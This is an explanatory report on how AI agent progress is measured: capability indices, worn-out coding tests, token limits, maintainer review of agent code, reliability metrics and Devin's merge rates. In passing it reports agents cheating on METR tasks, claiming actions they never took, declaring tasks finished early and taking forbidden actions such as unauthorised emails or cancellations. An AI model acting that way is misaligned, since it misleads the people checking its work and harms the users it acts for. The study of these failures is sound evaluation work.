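Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores from many tests into one number, and its construction has a lot in common with the time horizon. Epoch AI uses a method from educational testing called item response theory, which estimates models' ability and tests' difficulty together. In the version that Epoch AI describes for a similar index of mathematics, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is:

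p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. METR's formula has the same structure, but uses the time a human takes instead of difficulty. Epoch AI counts a question as hard if models that do well elsewhere get it wrong, so it doesn't need to time anyone. It can also extend the series when a test saturates, provided some models have taken both the old test and a harder one.

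The disadvantage is that the points have no meaning of their own. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, but nobody can convert the 20-point difference into hours of work. Epoch AI's pages *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* put the best score at about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The best score rose by about ten points a year up to GPT-5 and 16 points a year since.

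Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether such a speed-up is real using four measures: the Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, the mathematics index, and an index made from WeirdML, a test in which models write machine learning code. Epoch fitted eight kinds of trend to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola, which would reach infinity on a particular date. It fitted each trend to the earlier data, checked its predictions for the next six months, then added the next AI model and repeated the process. This penalises a complicated curve that fits the past well but predicts badly.

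Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Overall, a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, described the data most accurately. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several curves that bend upwards did nearly as well, so Epoch AI doesn't claim to know the exact rate.

On WeirdML, a single straight line fit the results best, with no acceleration. One possible reason is that WeirdML allows only five submissions and no outside tools, and companies haven't concentrated on training models to work that way. Another is that Epoch AI had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect a change.

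The three measures that accelerated depend mostly on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Companies can use such problems for reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and its training favours the successful ones. Epoch AI therefore warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks without an easy check. This suggests that coding agents may be improving faster at passing automatic tests than at writing well-designed or readable code.

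Epoch AI also varied which models it counted. One version used only models that set a record, and another used all the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Two more converted the records to daily values, so that frequent releases wouldn't look like faster progress. The overall conclusions held in all four versions. The choice of models can matter more in smaller datasets, and METR's series depends on which models it has had time to test. When METR's tracker reached the 16-hour limit, it had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

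Researchers still disagree about the shape of the trend. METR reports that an exponential fits its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, another LessWrong post, argues that the later data don't clearly favor one curve. A statistician who works with METR replied, agreeing with the post's method of calculating 80% time horizons. Epoch AI's results are compatible with the post's title, since they make a constant rate since 2023 unlikely but leave open several kinds of faster growth, which would soon diverge if extended.

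### How coding tests wear out

SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023, was for years the standard test of coding agents. An agent receives a bug report from a real open-source project and must change the code so that it passes a set of tests, many of which come from the fix that people wrote at the time. In 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that human reviewers had checked, partly to remove tests that would reject a valid fix. By early 2025 the best agents solved 40% to 52% of these problems.

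OpenAI abandoned the test on 23 February 2026. Baker (2026), in *Passing tests are not enough*, summarises its reasons as faulty test design and contamination, meaning that models had seen some of the problems during training and could partly succeed from memory. According to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions.

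That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. An agent that solved every problem correctly, but never happened to match what those tests demand, would score about 84%. Scores above that would therefore partly reflect luck or memory. The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole test, since OpenAI audited the problems most likely to be faulty. OpenAI had a commercial interest, because Anthropic's models had held the top score for most of the test's history. But Epoch AI, which doesn't sell models, rated the test "Flawed" in September.

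Some of these faults are hard to avoid in any test made from pull requests. OpenAI's later post *Separating signal from noise* explains that bug reports and code changes come out of long conversations between people, so the report often leaves out things the tests require. The people who wrote the tests wanted to check one particular change and had no reason to allow for other correct solutions. OpenAI adds that stronger models now make such flaws easier to find.

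Cognition, which makes Devin, replaced its own test before it was saturated. FrontierCode consists of tasks that open-source developers wrote from projects they maintain, each spending over 40 hours per task. The developers also wrote the marking criteria, which cover whether the code is correct and whether they would accept it. Some criteria are blocking, and a solution that fails any of them scores zero.

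Version 2.0 came out on 27 October 2026. According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), it uses 55% more projects and 43% more blocking criteria than before, and the model solutions change 89% more lines of code than those in version 1.1. Many of the new criteria test whether an agent does what a careful programmer would do without being told, such as fixing the same bug in a second place. Every model's score fell:

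| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | −9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | −10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | −26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | −19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | −21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | −22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | −26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | −24.6 |

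The scores fell because the test changed, not because any of these agents got worse. Cognition ran eight models on both versions, and the results rule out a simple conversion between old and new scores, since Opus 5.5 kept 83% of its old score and Kimi K3 only 40%. The new version separates the models much better, as the gap between the best and fifth-best scores grew from 7 points to 21.

Cognition's own model, SWE-2, dropped from third place to sixth. It may have suited the old tasks better because Cognition made both, but Kimi K3, which has no such connection, fell by about as much. Cognition published this result even though it reflects poorly on its own product, which is some reason to trust the comparison. Several companies appeared close to the leaders in the old version, but the new one shows a large gap behind Opus 5.5 and Astra.

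### Limits on computing

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a post from the summer of 2026, measured how much the institute's token limit affects its results. When AISI raised the limit on its hacking tasks from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, the 80% time horizon of the best models rose from roughly two hours to 14 hours.

The reason is that longer tasks need more tokens. AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed for a task with the time a person would take, using its own hacking tasks and METR's software tasks. The number of tokens grew as the human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs five to ten times as many tokens. An hour-long task takes millions of tokens, so a limit of 2.5 million stops many agents at about that length, whether or not they could have continued.

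The limit also affects the trend, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models released over the previous year, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper with the higher limit, which would shorten the doubling time by more than a third. So the pace of progress in a report depends partly on how much the tester was willing to spend on tokens.

The effect is smaller on software tests than in these figures. Much of AISI's post is based on *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), which raised the token limits on seven tests above the highest that testers usually allow. Raising the limit from 16 million to 30 million tokens added 0.3 percentage points on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench. Raising it from 7.3 million to 10 million added 1.3 points on TerminalBench, which tests work on a command line. Scores on a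 test of advanced mathematics rose by nearly 12 points when the limit went from one million to ten million.

In AISI's post, raising the limit from one million tokens to ten million produced a gain of about 25% on software tests. Many testers already allow more than one million, so they would gain much less. A coding score is therefore unlikely to be far too low if the tester set a generous limit and the tasks were of ordinary length. The risk of a misleading result is greater for long projects and for comparisons between testers who set different limits.

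McFadyen and colleagues also let agents submit more than one answer, which improved coding results more than extra tokens did. On SWE-Bench Pro, success rose by 14 points between the first submission and the best result. In half of the runs, the agent was told after each submission whether it was right. A programmer with a good set of tests can give an agent similar feedback, but many real tasks have no such check.

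METR has dealt with the problem of token limits by setting them high. Kwa and colleagues gave models enough tokens for their success rates to level off, and METR still checks this for each new model. But METR (2026) accepts that a score at a fixed budget is unsatisfactory if results keep improving with a larger one. AISI has kept its lower limit for the published hacking series, but it now also tests models at several limits and recommends that others report results as a curve.

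In July 2026 METR proposed measuring an agent's expenditure horizon, the largest budget at which it does at least as well as a person with the same amount to spend. Agents tend to improve quickly and then level off, while people start slowly but keep improving, so above some budget a person is the better choice. METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026) applies the measure to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. There, each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour.

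According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the best agents had expenditure horizons in the low thousands of dollars, compared with an estimated $250,000 of human effort on the whole contest. The newest models in METR's study were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and stronger ones were already available. The measure also has a ceiling, because if an agent beats people at every budget, the agent and human curves never cross and there is no expenditure horizon to report.

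### Whether maintainers would accept the code

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026) examined whether code that passes SWE-bench Verified's tests would be good enough for the projects it was written for. Four maintainers of three of those projects reviewed 296 changes written by agents, nearly all of which had passed the tests, without knowing whether a person or an agent had written each one. On average, the agents' success rate was 24 percentage points lower when judged by the maintainers than when judged by the automatic tests.

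This figure already allows for strict reviewers. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided every approval rate by 68%, so an agent with 34% approval would count as 50%. Without this adjustment, the gap would be 35 points. Readers need the adjustment to interpret headlines such as The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, because the same maintainers also rejected about a third of the human code.

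Reviewers rejected some changes for poor style or ignoring the project's conventions, and others because they broke unrelated code or failed to fix the bug. Changes from newer Anthropic models had fewer of the serious faults. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the share of acceptable changes hardly rose, but many solutions went from failing the tests to passing them with poor code. Readers would therefore see clear progress between these two models if a report gave only the test score, but almost none if it gave only the maintainers' decisions.

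METR assumed that maintainers would also reject any change that failed the tests. It checked 31 such changes, covering 27 bugs, and found only one bug for which the tests had rejected valid work. Correcting for this error rate hardly changed METR's results. The finding is compatible with OpenAI's audit, despite the apparent conflict, because OpenAI looked at problems that models often failed, and a faulty test affects results only when it rejects a correct solution.

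METR doesn't claim that agents can't write acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, while a human programmer would normally revise a change after review. Better instructions might have prevented many of the style problems. On the other hand, the maintainers didn't require agents to write tests for their changes, as a real project might. The human fixes were also small, averaging only about 17 lines.

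The evidence on the trend is much weaker than the evidence on the gap. Agents' success rate as judged by maintainers rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than their success rate on the automatic tests, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR left out GPT-5, which had not been the best model at its release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, so it could easily be zero. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and the gap may have changed since.

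## Repeated tests of how agents fail

When an agent's score rises from 60% to 80%, it fails half as often, but the score doesn't show whether it still fails on the same tasks, whether it notices when it fails, or how much damage its failures do. Rabanser and colleagues measured these things separately in 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released over about 24 months. The oldest include GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, and the newest include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers ran the same tests on old and new models, which avoids many of the usual series breaks. They post the results on Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public web page.

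### How the Princeton study measures reliability

The Princeton group tested each model on 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark the AI Index also reports, and on 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. In these tasks, the agent talks to a simulated airline customer and changes bookings or issues refunds in a database. The group left out the other 24 tasks because earlier research had found errors in them.

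Agents attempted every task five times under identical conditions. In further runs, the researchers reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data, or made the agent's tools fail 20% of the time. After each task, they also asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. An older language model, GPT-4o, then checked the records of the runs for rule violations, such as cancelling a booking without the customer's consent.

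These results go into 12 metrics, each between 0 and 1, which Rabanser and colleagues group into the four dimensions described earlier:

| Dimension | Metrics | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the success rate on a task |
| | Choice of actions, order of actions | Similarity between pairs of runs (two metrics) |
| | Resources | Falls as cost and time vary more from run to run |
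| Robustness | Tool faults, changed formats, reworded instructions | Accuracy under each condition divided by normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1 (three metrics) |
| Predictability | Calibration | Match between stated confidence and actual success |
| | Discrimination | How often the agent is more confident about a success than about a failure |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result |
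| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a broken rule |
| | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of violations |

The contrast between the hypothetical Agents A and B would be greatest at 50% accuracy. A steady agent that always solves the same half of the tasks and never solves the rest scores 1 for outcome consistency, while an erratic agent with a 50% chance of solving each task scores 0. The steady agent's pass@5 and pass^5 are both 50%, while the erratic agent's are 97% and 3%.

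In practice the erratic agent would score above zero, because its observed success rate over five attempts can't be exactly 0.5. Its average score over many tasks would be about 0.2.

Calibration and discrimination are also easy to confuse. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every task and solves 70% of them is perfectly calibrated. But its confidence doesn't help identify the failures, so its discrimination is 0.5, the same as guessing. A company that wants to send doubtful cases to a person needs an agent with good discrimination.

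The overall score is the average of three figures, one each for consistency, robustness and predictability. The researchers average the metrics for outcome, actions and resources to get the consistency figure, and the three robustness metrics to get the robustness figure. For predictability they use the Brier score alone, because it already reflects both calibration and discrimination. They leave safety out of the overall score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster in the other 1% would still get a high average.

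### What improved over 24 months

Calibration clearly improved. Older models often reported high confidence in tasks they had failed, while the confidence of the newest ones, Anthropic's in particular, is closer to their real success rates. On τ-bench, however, all the agents were still severely overconfident. Discrimination, or how well an agent's confidence separates the tasks it completes from those it fails, improved on τ-bench from a very low level but stayed flat or got worse on GAIA.

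Recent models also broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Rabanser and colleagues report that most violations were of low or moderate severity, but this depends on how they grouped the severity scores. They told GPT-4o that 6 to 8 out of 10 meant high severity, such as exposing personal data, but counted those scores as medium in their metric. They also counted scores they had defined as medium as low.

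Consistency improved little. Agents chose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order, and on GAIA the cost of a run varied widely. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can attempt a task in more ways.

Most agents coped well with changed formats and with tool failures such as server errors, so those two metrics are near their maximum and can't show much further progress. Rewording the instructions, for example from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan", still caused trouble, especially on GAIA. The researchers attribute this to GAIA's open-ended questions, because an agent that reads a question slightly differently may start a different search and never get back on track.

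The overall score improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. When the group added the newest models in 2026, accuracy jumped again, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

### Whether reliability really lags behind accuracy

The study's main claim is that reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy. However, the overall reliability score depends on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of it. If an agent claims full confidence on every task, the squared gap between confidence and result is 0 for each success and 1 for each failure, so its predictability score equals its accuracy. A very overconfident agent can therefore raise its reliability score just by solving more tasks.

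Accuracy also sets a minimum for outcome consistency. An agent that is 80% accurate scores at least 0.36, which was Agent B's score in the earlier example, and an agent that is 95% accurate scores at least 0.81.

The link also appears on the tracker's leaderboard, where accuracy and overall reliability have a correlation of about 0.92 across 15 agents (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). Accuracy has a correlation of 0.93 with predictability alone, but only 0.54 with consistency. The most accurate agents are generally the most reliable by this measure, and the Brier score is probably the main reason.

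Part of the lag comes from the scale. The least accurate agent on the leaderboard solves 16.7% of tasks but has a reliability of 0.69, and the highest reliability of any agent is 0.87. Robustness, which makes up a third of the reliability score, is already 0.92 or more for 12 of the 15 agents. Because reliability starts at 0.69 and can't exceed 1, it has less room to rise than accuracy, so its trend line will look flatter.

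The individual metrics are more informative, and on the leaderboard they show somewhat better results than the researchers' summary suggests. The four most accurate agents, which solve about 75% to 80% of tasks, score between 0.81 and 0.87 for outcome consistency. Ten of the other 11 score 0.73 or less. The exception is the least accurate agent, which scores 0.80 because it nearly always fails.

It is also uncertain how far the results apply to coding agents. Neither GAIA nor τ-bench tests software engineering, and the group ran each with a single scaffold. It plans to test the scaffolds that programmers use, such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. A coding agent can run a project's tests and find its own mistakes, which might make it more predictable than an agent answering questions from the web. τ-bench also now has only 26 tasks, so each task accounts for nearly four percentage points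 of accuracy.

The comparison between old and new models isn't quite even either. The researchers set temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, to zero. Reasoning models don't let users change this setting, so those ran at the default. Since most of the recent models are reasoning models, the tests may have made the newer agents look less consistent than they would have under equal conditions.

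An early version of the study also contained an error, which four readers found independently. The researchers had used a formula for estimating how much results would vary in an unlimited number of runs, where they needed the variation in the five runs they had. As a result, any task on which the five results weren't all the same scored zero:

| Successes in five attempts | Score with the error | Corrected score |
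|---|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 or 1 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 3 or 2 | 0 | 0.04 |

The error made every agent that wasn't perfectly consistent look worse than it was. *New Paper*, in which Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan announced the early version, gave a range of 30% to 75% for outcome consistency, which was affected by the error. On the corrected leaderboard, which also includes newer models, the range is 55% to 87%.

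At the same time, Princeton University researchers closed three gaps in their GAIA scaffold that had let agents find the test's answers, and fixed a fault that had made agents fail every task with an Excel spreadsheet. They report that the general trend was the same after all these corrections.

Rabanser and colleagues have also replied to the objection that a sufficiently capable agent would be reliable anyway. They accept this for an agent that never fails, but point out that current agents are far from that, and that two agents with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways. On their leaderboard, for example, an agent with 50.3% accuracy has a reliability of 0.80, while one with 52.8% accuracy has a reliability of 0.73. For high-stakes unattended work, they think accuracy would have to reach 99.9% to 99.999% before reliability stopped mattering.

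The researchers reply to the charge that their choice of metrics is subjective by saying that they took the dimensions from established engineering fields and settled the list before running any experiments. They accept that consistency isn't always desirable, since a brainstorming tool should produce different ideas each time, and suggest that users leave out any metric that doesn't suit their purpose. They also concede that progress on these metrics can be slower than progress in accuracy and still be reasonably fast.

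These replies justify measuring reliability separately, but the overall score still mixes reliability with accuracy and has little room to rise. Good evidence shows that accuracy doesn't guarantee reliability, but the amount by which reliability lags behind accuracy depends too much on the scale to be worth quoting.

### Solving a task once and solving it every time

A simpler way to track consistency is to repeat each task and count the tasks on which an agent succeeds every time. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents three attempts at each of 300 tasks and counted an attempt as a pass if it scored at least 0.75 out of 1. It first tested 14 models and later tested three newer ones on the 161 tasks in the General group, which are mostly office work such as sorting email and coordinating calendars.

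| Model | Solved in all three attempts | Solved in one or two | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.8% | 10.0% | 19.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 75.2% | 16.1% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.2% | 15.6% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.9% | 21.4% | 15.7% |
| GLM 5 Turbo | 57.1% | 16.8% | 26.1% |
| GLM 5.2 | 65.8% | 17.4% | 16.8% |

The middle column is the gap between pass@3 and pass^3. For Claude Opus, it grew from 10.0 to 16.1 points because pass@3 rose more (from 80.8% to 91.3%) than pass^3 did (from 70.8% to 75.2%). Ye and colleagues conclude that the gap between solving a task once and solving it every time is widening among the best models.

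The number of tasks solved every time was higher for Opus 4.8 than for its predecessor, and the number never solved fell by more than half, so this is not a loss of reliability. The number solved only sometimes grew from 16 to 26. Many tasks seem to have moved from "never" to "sometimes", which is progress, though users may find it frustrating.

Consistency can also be measured as the share of tasks a model solved all three times, out of those it solved at least once. From one model to the next, this share fell from 88% to 82% for Claude Opus and from 79% to 75% for GPT, but rose from 77% to 79% for GLM. A single change of model in each family is too little to establish a trend.

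Ye and colleagues also made the simulated services fail at random. As the chance of failure rose from zero to 60%, pass@3 hardly changed, but pass^3 fell by up to 24 points. The Princeton group found that most agents handle failing tools well, but the two results are compatible. The Princeton metric is based on average accuracy with a 20% chance of failure, which falls only slightly if an agent usually recovers. Pass^3 requires success on all three attempts, so occasional failures to recover lower it more, especially when the services fail much more often.

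### Following every instruction

*SkillForgeBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measures a different kind of reliability, whether an agent meets every requirement of a job. Its 842 tasks are built from "skills", written procedures that people share to show agents how to do a type of work, such as checking the references in a paper. Each task has one checklist for the finished work and another for how the agent did it. The second might require the agent to test a solution before handing it over.

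The researchers calculate a loose score, which is the share of checklist items the agent meets, and a strict score, which is the share of tasks on which it meets every item. With the written procedure available, Opus 4.8 met 85.7% of the items for finished work, but met all of them on only 40.9% of tasks. Its strict score on the checklist for how it did the work was 27.7%.

To see how scores change over time, Li and colleagues plotted eight models against their release dates and fitted straight lines. The slopes, in percentage points per month, were:

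| Checklist | Loose score | Strict score |
|---|---|---|
| Finished work, with the written procedure | 1.32 | 1.82 |
| Finished work, without it | 1.14 | 0.96 |
| Way of working, with the written procedure | 2.17 | 2.08 |

Agents' way of working improved faster than their finished work. This is compatible with the Princeton finding that reliability lags, because the two studies measure different things. An agent can follow a procedure more closely than older agents did and still succeed at a task on one run and fail it on another.

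The slopes are also uncertain. With eight models, a correlation must exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant by the usual standard, and the correlations for the strict scores are between 0.50 and 0.57. The models also differ in size and maker as well as age. Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model, has the lowest strict score for finished work, and its older release date is only one possible reason. The test leaves out OpenAI's models because Li and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to build the tasks and thought this might favour OpenAI's models.

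About 23% of the tasks are software engineering, including writing, restructuring and debugging code. That makes SkillForgeBench more relevant to coding agents than the Princeton tests, but its slopes combine all kinds of work. Another 27 tasks concern security and privacy, but most cover jobs such as responding to an attack or auditing compliance, so they can't show whether the code agents write is becoming more secure.

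### How researchers sort failures

To find out why agents fail, Ye and colleagues read the records of 100 failed attempts at the General tasks, discussed each until they agreed, and settled on eight failure modes. They then described the modes in instructions to a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which assigned one mode to each of the 648 cases in which one of the 14 original models had failed a task all three times.

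| Failure mode | What the agent did | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information gathering | Acted on an assumption without reading the data it had | 21.9% |
| Wrong argument values | Used the right tool on the wrong record, recipient or filter | 17.6% |
| Quality gap | Followed the right procedure but produced inadequate content | 17.6% |
| Instruction misunderstanding | Solved a different task or ignored a constraint | 15.6% |
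| Premature termination | Declared the task complete with steps missing | 14.2% |
| Error recovery failure | Met a tool error and never got past it | 8.2% |
| Hallucinated success | Reported an action that it had not taken | 2.5% |
| Wrong tool choice | Chose a tool that couldn't do the job | 2.5% |

Fixing any one failure mode would leave most failures in place. The low figure for wrong tool choice suggests that these agents usually choose the right tool, and that their failures come from how they use it.

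The percentages are shares of failures. The 14 models and 161 tasks make 2,254 combinations, and 648 of them (29%) failed on all three attempts. Missing information gathering therefore accounted for about 6% of all combinations.

The shares also depend on which models are in the test. Nemotron 3 Super, the weakest of the 14, failed about 105 tasks all three times, while Opus 4.6 failed about 31. Nemotron therefore counts more than three times as much as Opus in the totals. Replacing it with a stronger model could change every percentage in the table, even if the other agents stayed the same.

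The method leaves out failures that occur in only one or two of three attempts. This is the group that grew in the newer models of all three families, and it may well have different causes. An agent that never reads the customer's file will probably fail every time, while one that occasionally gives up early would often succeed on a second try.

Using a language model to sort or score failures is cheap, but the model can miss some. Ye and colleagues compared two ways of detecting violations of safety rules, such as emailing someone the task hadn't authorised. In one, a program matched the agent's recorded actions against a list of forbidden ones. In the other, a language model read the full transcript and the code of the grading program. On five models, the language model missed 12 (44%) of the 27 violations that the program found. Two people reviewed those 12 cases without knowing which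 method had flagged them, and they agreed with the program every time.

The language model missed the same 12 even when it was given the services' own logs. Across all 14 models, it missed 37 of 96. Ye and colleagues therefore use fixed rules wherever they can write them, and use a language model only for open-ended questions, such as the quality of a text.

This matters for the Princeton results because GPT-4o alone decided whether an agent had broken a rule, and it may have missed many violations too. If it missed the same proportion for old and new models, the improvement in compliance would still be real, but newer agents might break rules in ways that are harder to spot. The Princeton group lists human checks of these judgements as future work.

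On open-ended scoring, language models do better. In Claw-Eval they gave the same score as people on 95% of 300 sampled checklist items. Li and colleagues report 96% agreement in SkillForgeBench, and also give Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so the raters' kappa of about 0.90 is very high. It implies that two raters judging Opus 4.8's work would have agreed on about 64% of the items by chance, because the work met most of the requirements.

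Even so, the scores depended heavily on the judge. Li and colleagues first used GPT-5.5, then rescored 50 tasks with Claude Sonnet 5.5. With the written procedure, the strict score for finished work fell from 52% to 30% for Opus 4.8, from 42% to 28% for GLM-5.2, and from 20% to 8% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. Li and colleagues stress that the ranking stayed the same, which is reassuring for comparing models at one time.

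It is a serious problem for a trend. At 1.82 points a month, the 22-point fall for Opus 4.8 equals about a year of progress. Strict scoring makes this worse, because a stricter judge can fail a whole task by rejecting one item. A publisher that replaced its judge between two editions, perhaps because the old model was no longer available, could therefore report a collapse or a sudden improvement in reliability when the agents hadn't changed.

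### Why failure categories seldom last

It is easier to agree on whether an agent failed than on why. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sorts failures into five types: choosing the wrong tool, giving a tool invalid values or leaving values out, omitting a required tool call, repeating an unhelpful call, and calling tools in the wrong order. Most of the researchers work at Vectara, whose agent software was one of the three frameworks tested.

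Naik and colleagues give the example of an agent that creates a calendar event without first checking for conflicts, which they classify as a missing tool call. In Claw-Eval's scheme it could be missing information gathering, because the agent didn't look at the calendar, or premature termination, because it skipped a required step. Claw-Eval allows only one label per case, so two people sorting this case could reasonably choose different labels.

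The results are hard to compare for the same reason. In Naik and colleagues' test, the stronger models failed mainly by leaving out required calls, which made up 52% to 57% of their failures. Among the weaker models, wrong tool choices and repeated calls together made up as much as 58%. Wrong tool choice was only 2.5% in Claw-Eval. The difference could come from the models, the tasks or the definitions, and the published shares aren't enough to separate these.

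Tracking failure modes over time would require the same categories every year, which is hard to maintain. Researchers usually derive categories from the failures they observe, so the list reflects that year's agents. New kinds of failure don't fit the old list, and researchers have little reason to keep counting a failure once it becomes rare. Wrong tool choice, for example, is already close to disappearing from Claw-Eval's table.

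The categories also depend on what the test records. Naik and colleagues can tell when an agent uses tools in the wrong order because each of their tasks has one correct sequence of actions, and they excluded tasks with several equally good solutions. Most programming tasks can be solved in many ways, so a coding test could hardly use that category.

There is also no standard list of categories to adopt. Li and colleagues cite Claw-Eval but sort their checklist items into six different categories, such as following the steps in order and staying within the scope of the job. Rabanser and colleagues compare the field to the early days of software engineering, when people counted defects before they had formal theories of reliability. They think it's better to start measuring now than to wait for agreed definitions. That is sensible, but much of this year's data may not fit next year's categories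 as a result.

Testers can partly remedy this by keeping the records of old runs and sorting them again. Most other series lack this option, since a survey can't go back and ask last year's respondents a new question. Ye and colleagues store the evidence behind each score and the type of each violation, so others can apply a different penalty without running the agents again. If publishers kept transcripts for several years, they could revise their categories and recalculate the whole series, much as statistical agencies do after a change of definition. They would need to use the same judge for every year.

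### How the definition of failure changes capability

The definition of failure also affects capability scores. In one Claw-Eval task, the agent receives an email asking it to notify "Manager Zhang" about a budget meeting, but the contact list contains three people called Zhang. An agent that writes to one of them without asking scores zero, however good its message is, because Ye and colleagues multiply the score by zero when an agent takes a forbidden action. Nine of the 14 models scored zero on all three attempts. A test that only checked whether a Zhang had received a correct message would have given many of them credit.

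The Princeton study scores the two questions separately. An agent that changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check counts as accurate, and the violation lowers only its safety score. Claw-Eval's approach suits someone who would never accept the violation, while the Princeton approach is more informative for someone who could prevent it another way, such as by making the booking system require proof of identity.

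In METR's series, the largest known gap between results under different definitions comes from how METR scores cheating. In June 2026, its 50% time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 hours if attempts in which the model cheated counted as failures, 71 hours if they were left out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as passes. The choice matters most on long tasks, where a few extra passes can move the 50% point of the fitted curve a long way.

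The highest of METR's figures is about 25 times the lowest. Closing that gap would take about 19 months at the 4.2-month doubling time that METR's recent data imply. The two higher figures also far exceed the length of METR's longest tasks, which take a person about 30 hours, so they depend on extending the curve to task lengths that METR never tested.

Someone who wants to leave an agent alone with a long project should treat cheating as failure, since the project won't be finished. That rule is too harsh for estimating what the model could do if it tried to solve the task honestly, because it might have succeeded without cheating. Excluding the cheating attempts can also bias the estimate, because models may cheat most on the tasks they find hardest, which would leave a set of tasks that is too easy. METR was right to publish all three figures, and anyone who bases a trend line on only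 one of them would need to state which rule they used and apply it to every earlier model.

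## Records from coding agents in use

Records of coding agents in use cover work that somebody wanted done in projects that people depend on, whereas in tests, the testers choose the tasks and nobody has to maintain the code afterwards. The most common figure from these records is the merge rate, the share of an agent's pull requests that people accept into the project. Cognition's *Devin's 2025 Performance Review* (2025) put Devin's merge rate at 67%, up from 34% a year earlier.

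### Cognition's figures for Devin

Cognition published its review of Devin in November 2025, 18 months after launching the agent, and modelled it on an employee's appraisal. Cognition found that Devin was strongest at tasks that would take a junior engineer four to eight hours and that had clear requirements and easily checked results. At one bank, Devin migrated each data-processing file in three to four hours, compared with 30 to 40 hours for a human engineer. At another organisation, developers took an average of 30 minutes to fix a security vulnerability, while Devin took 1.5 minutes.

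The weaknesses are more informative, because Cognition had no commercial reason to exaggerate them. Devin couldn't complete an ambiguous project using its own judgement. In visual design, for example, it needed to be given exact colours and spacing. It also usually did worse when users kept adding instructions after it had started, whereas a junior engineer can improve with coaching. Cognition concluded that engineers have to define the work carefully at the start.

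That advice could itself raise the merge rate, because customers who learned to give Devin only well-defined tasks would accept more of its pull requests even if Devin stayed the same. The review doesn't give the mix of tasks in either year or identify the customers included, so readers can't tell how much of the rise came from a better agent. It also omits how many pull requests Devin opened. Devin had merged hundreds of thousands in total, so chance alone probably can't explain the rise, but a few large customers could. The review doesn't cover what happened after merging either, such as how often somebody had to undo or repair Devin's code.

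The review doesn't define the merge rate either. LogicStar, which runs a public tracker of agents' pull requests, divides merged pull requests by closed ones. Other trackers divide by all pull requests, including those still open. If people have merged 60 of 100 pull requests, rejected 20 and left 20 open, the first method gives 75% and the second 60%.

In November 2026 the head of Cognition's Japanese subsidiary told the Japanese technology site @IT that the merge rate had risen from 40% a year earlier to over 80%. These figures may not be comparable with Cognition's earlier 34% and 67%. Cognition published the 67% in November 2025, so if "a year earlier" means a year before the interview, the 40% must measure something else.

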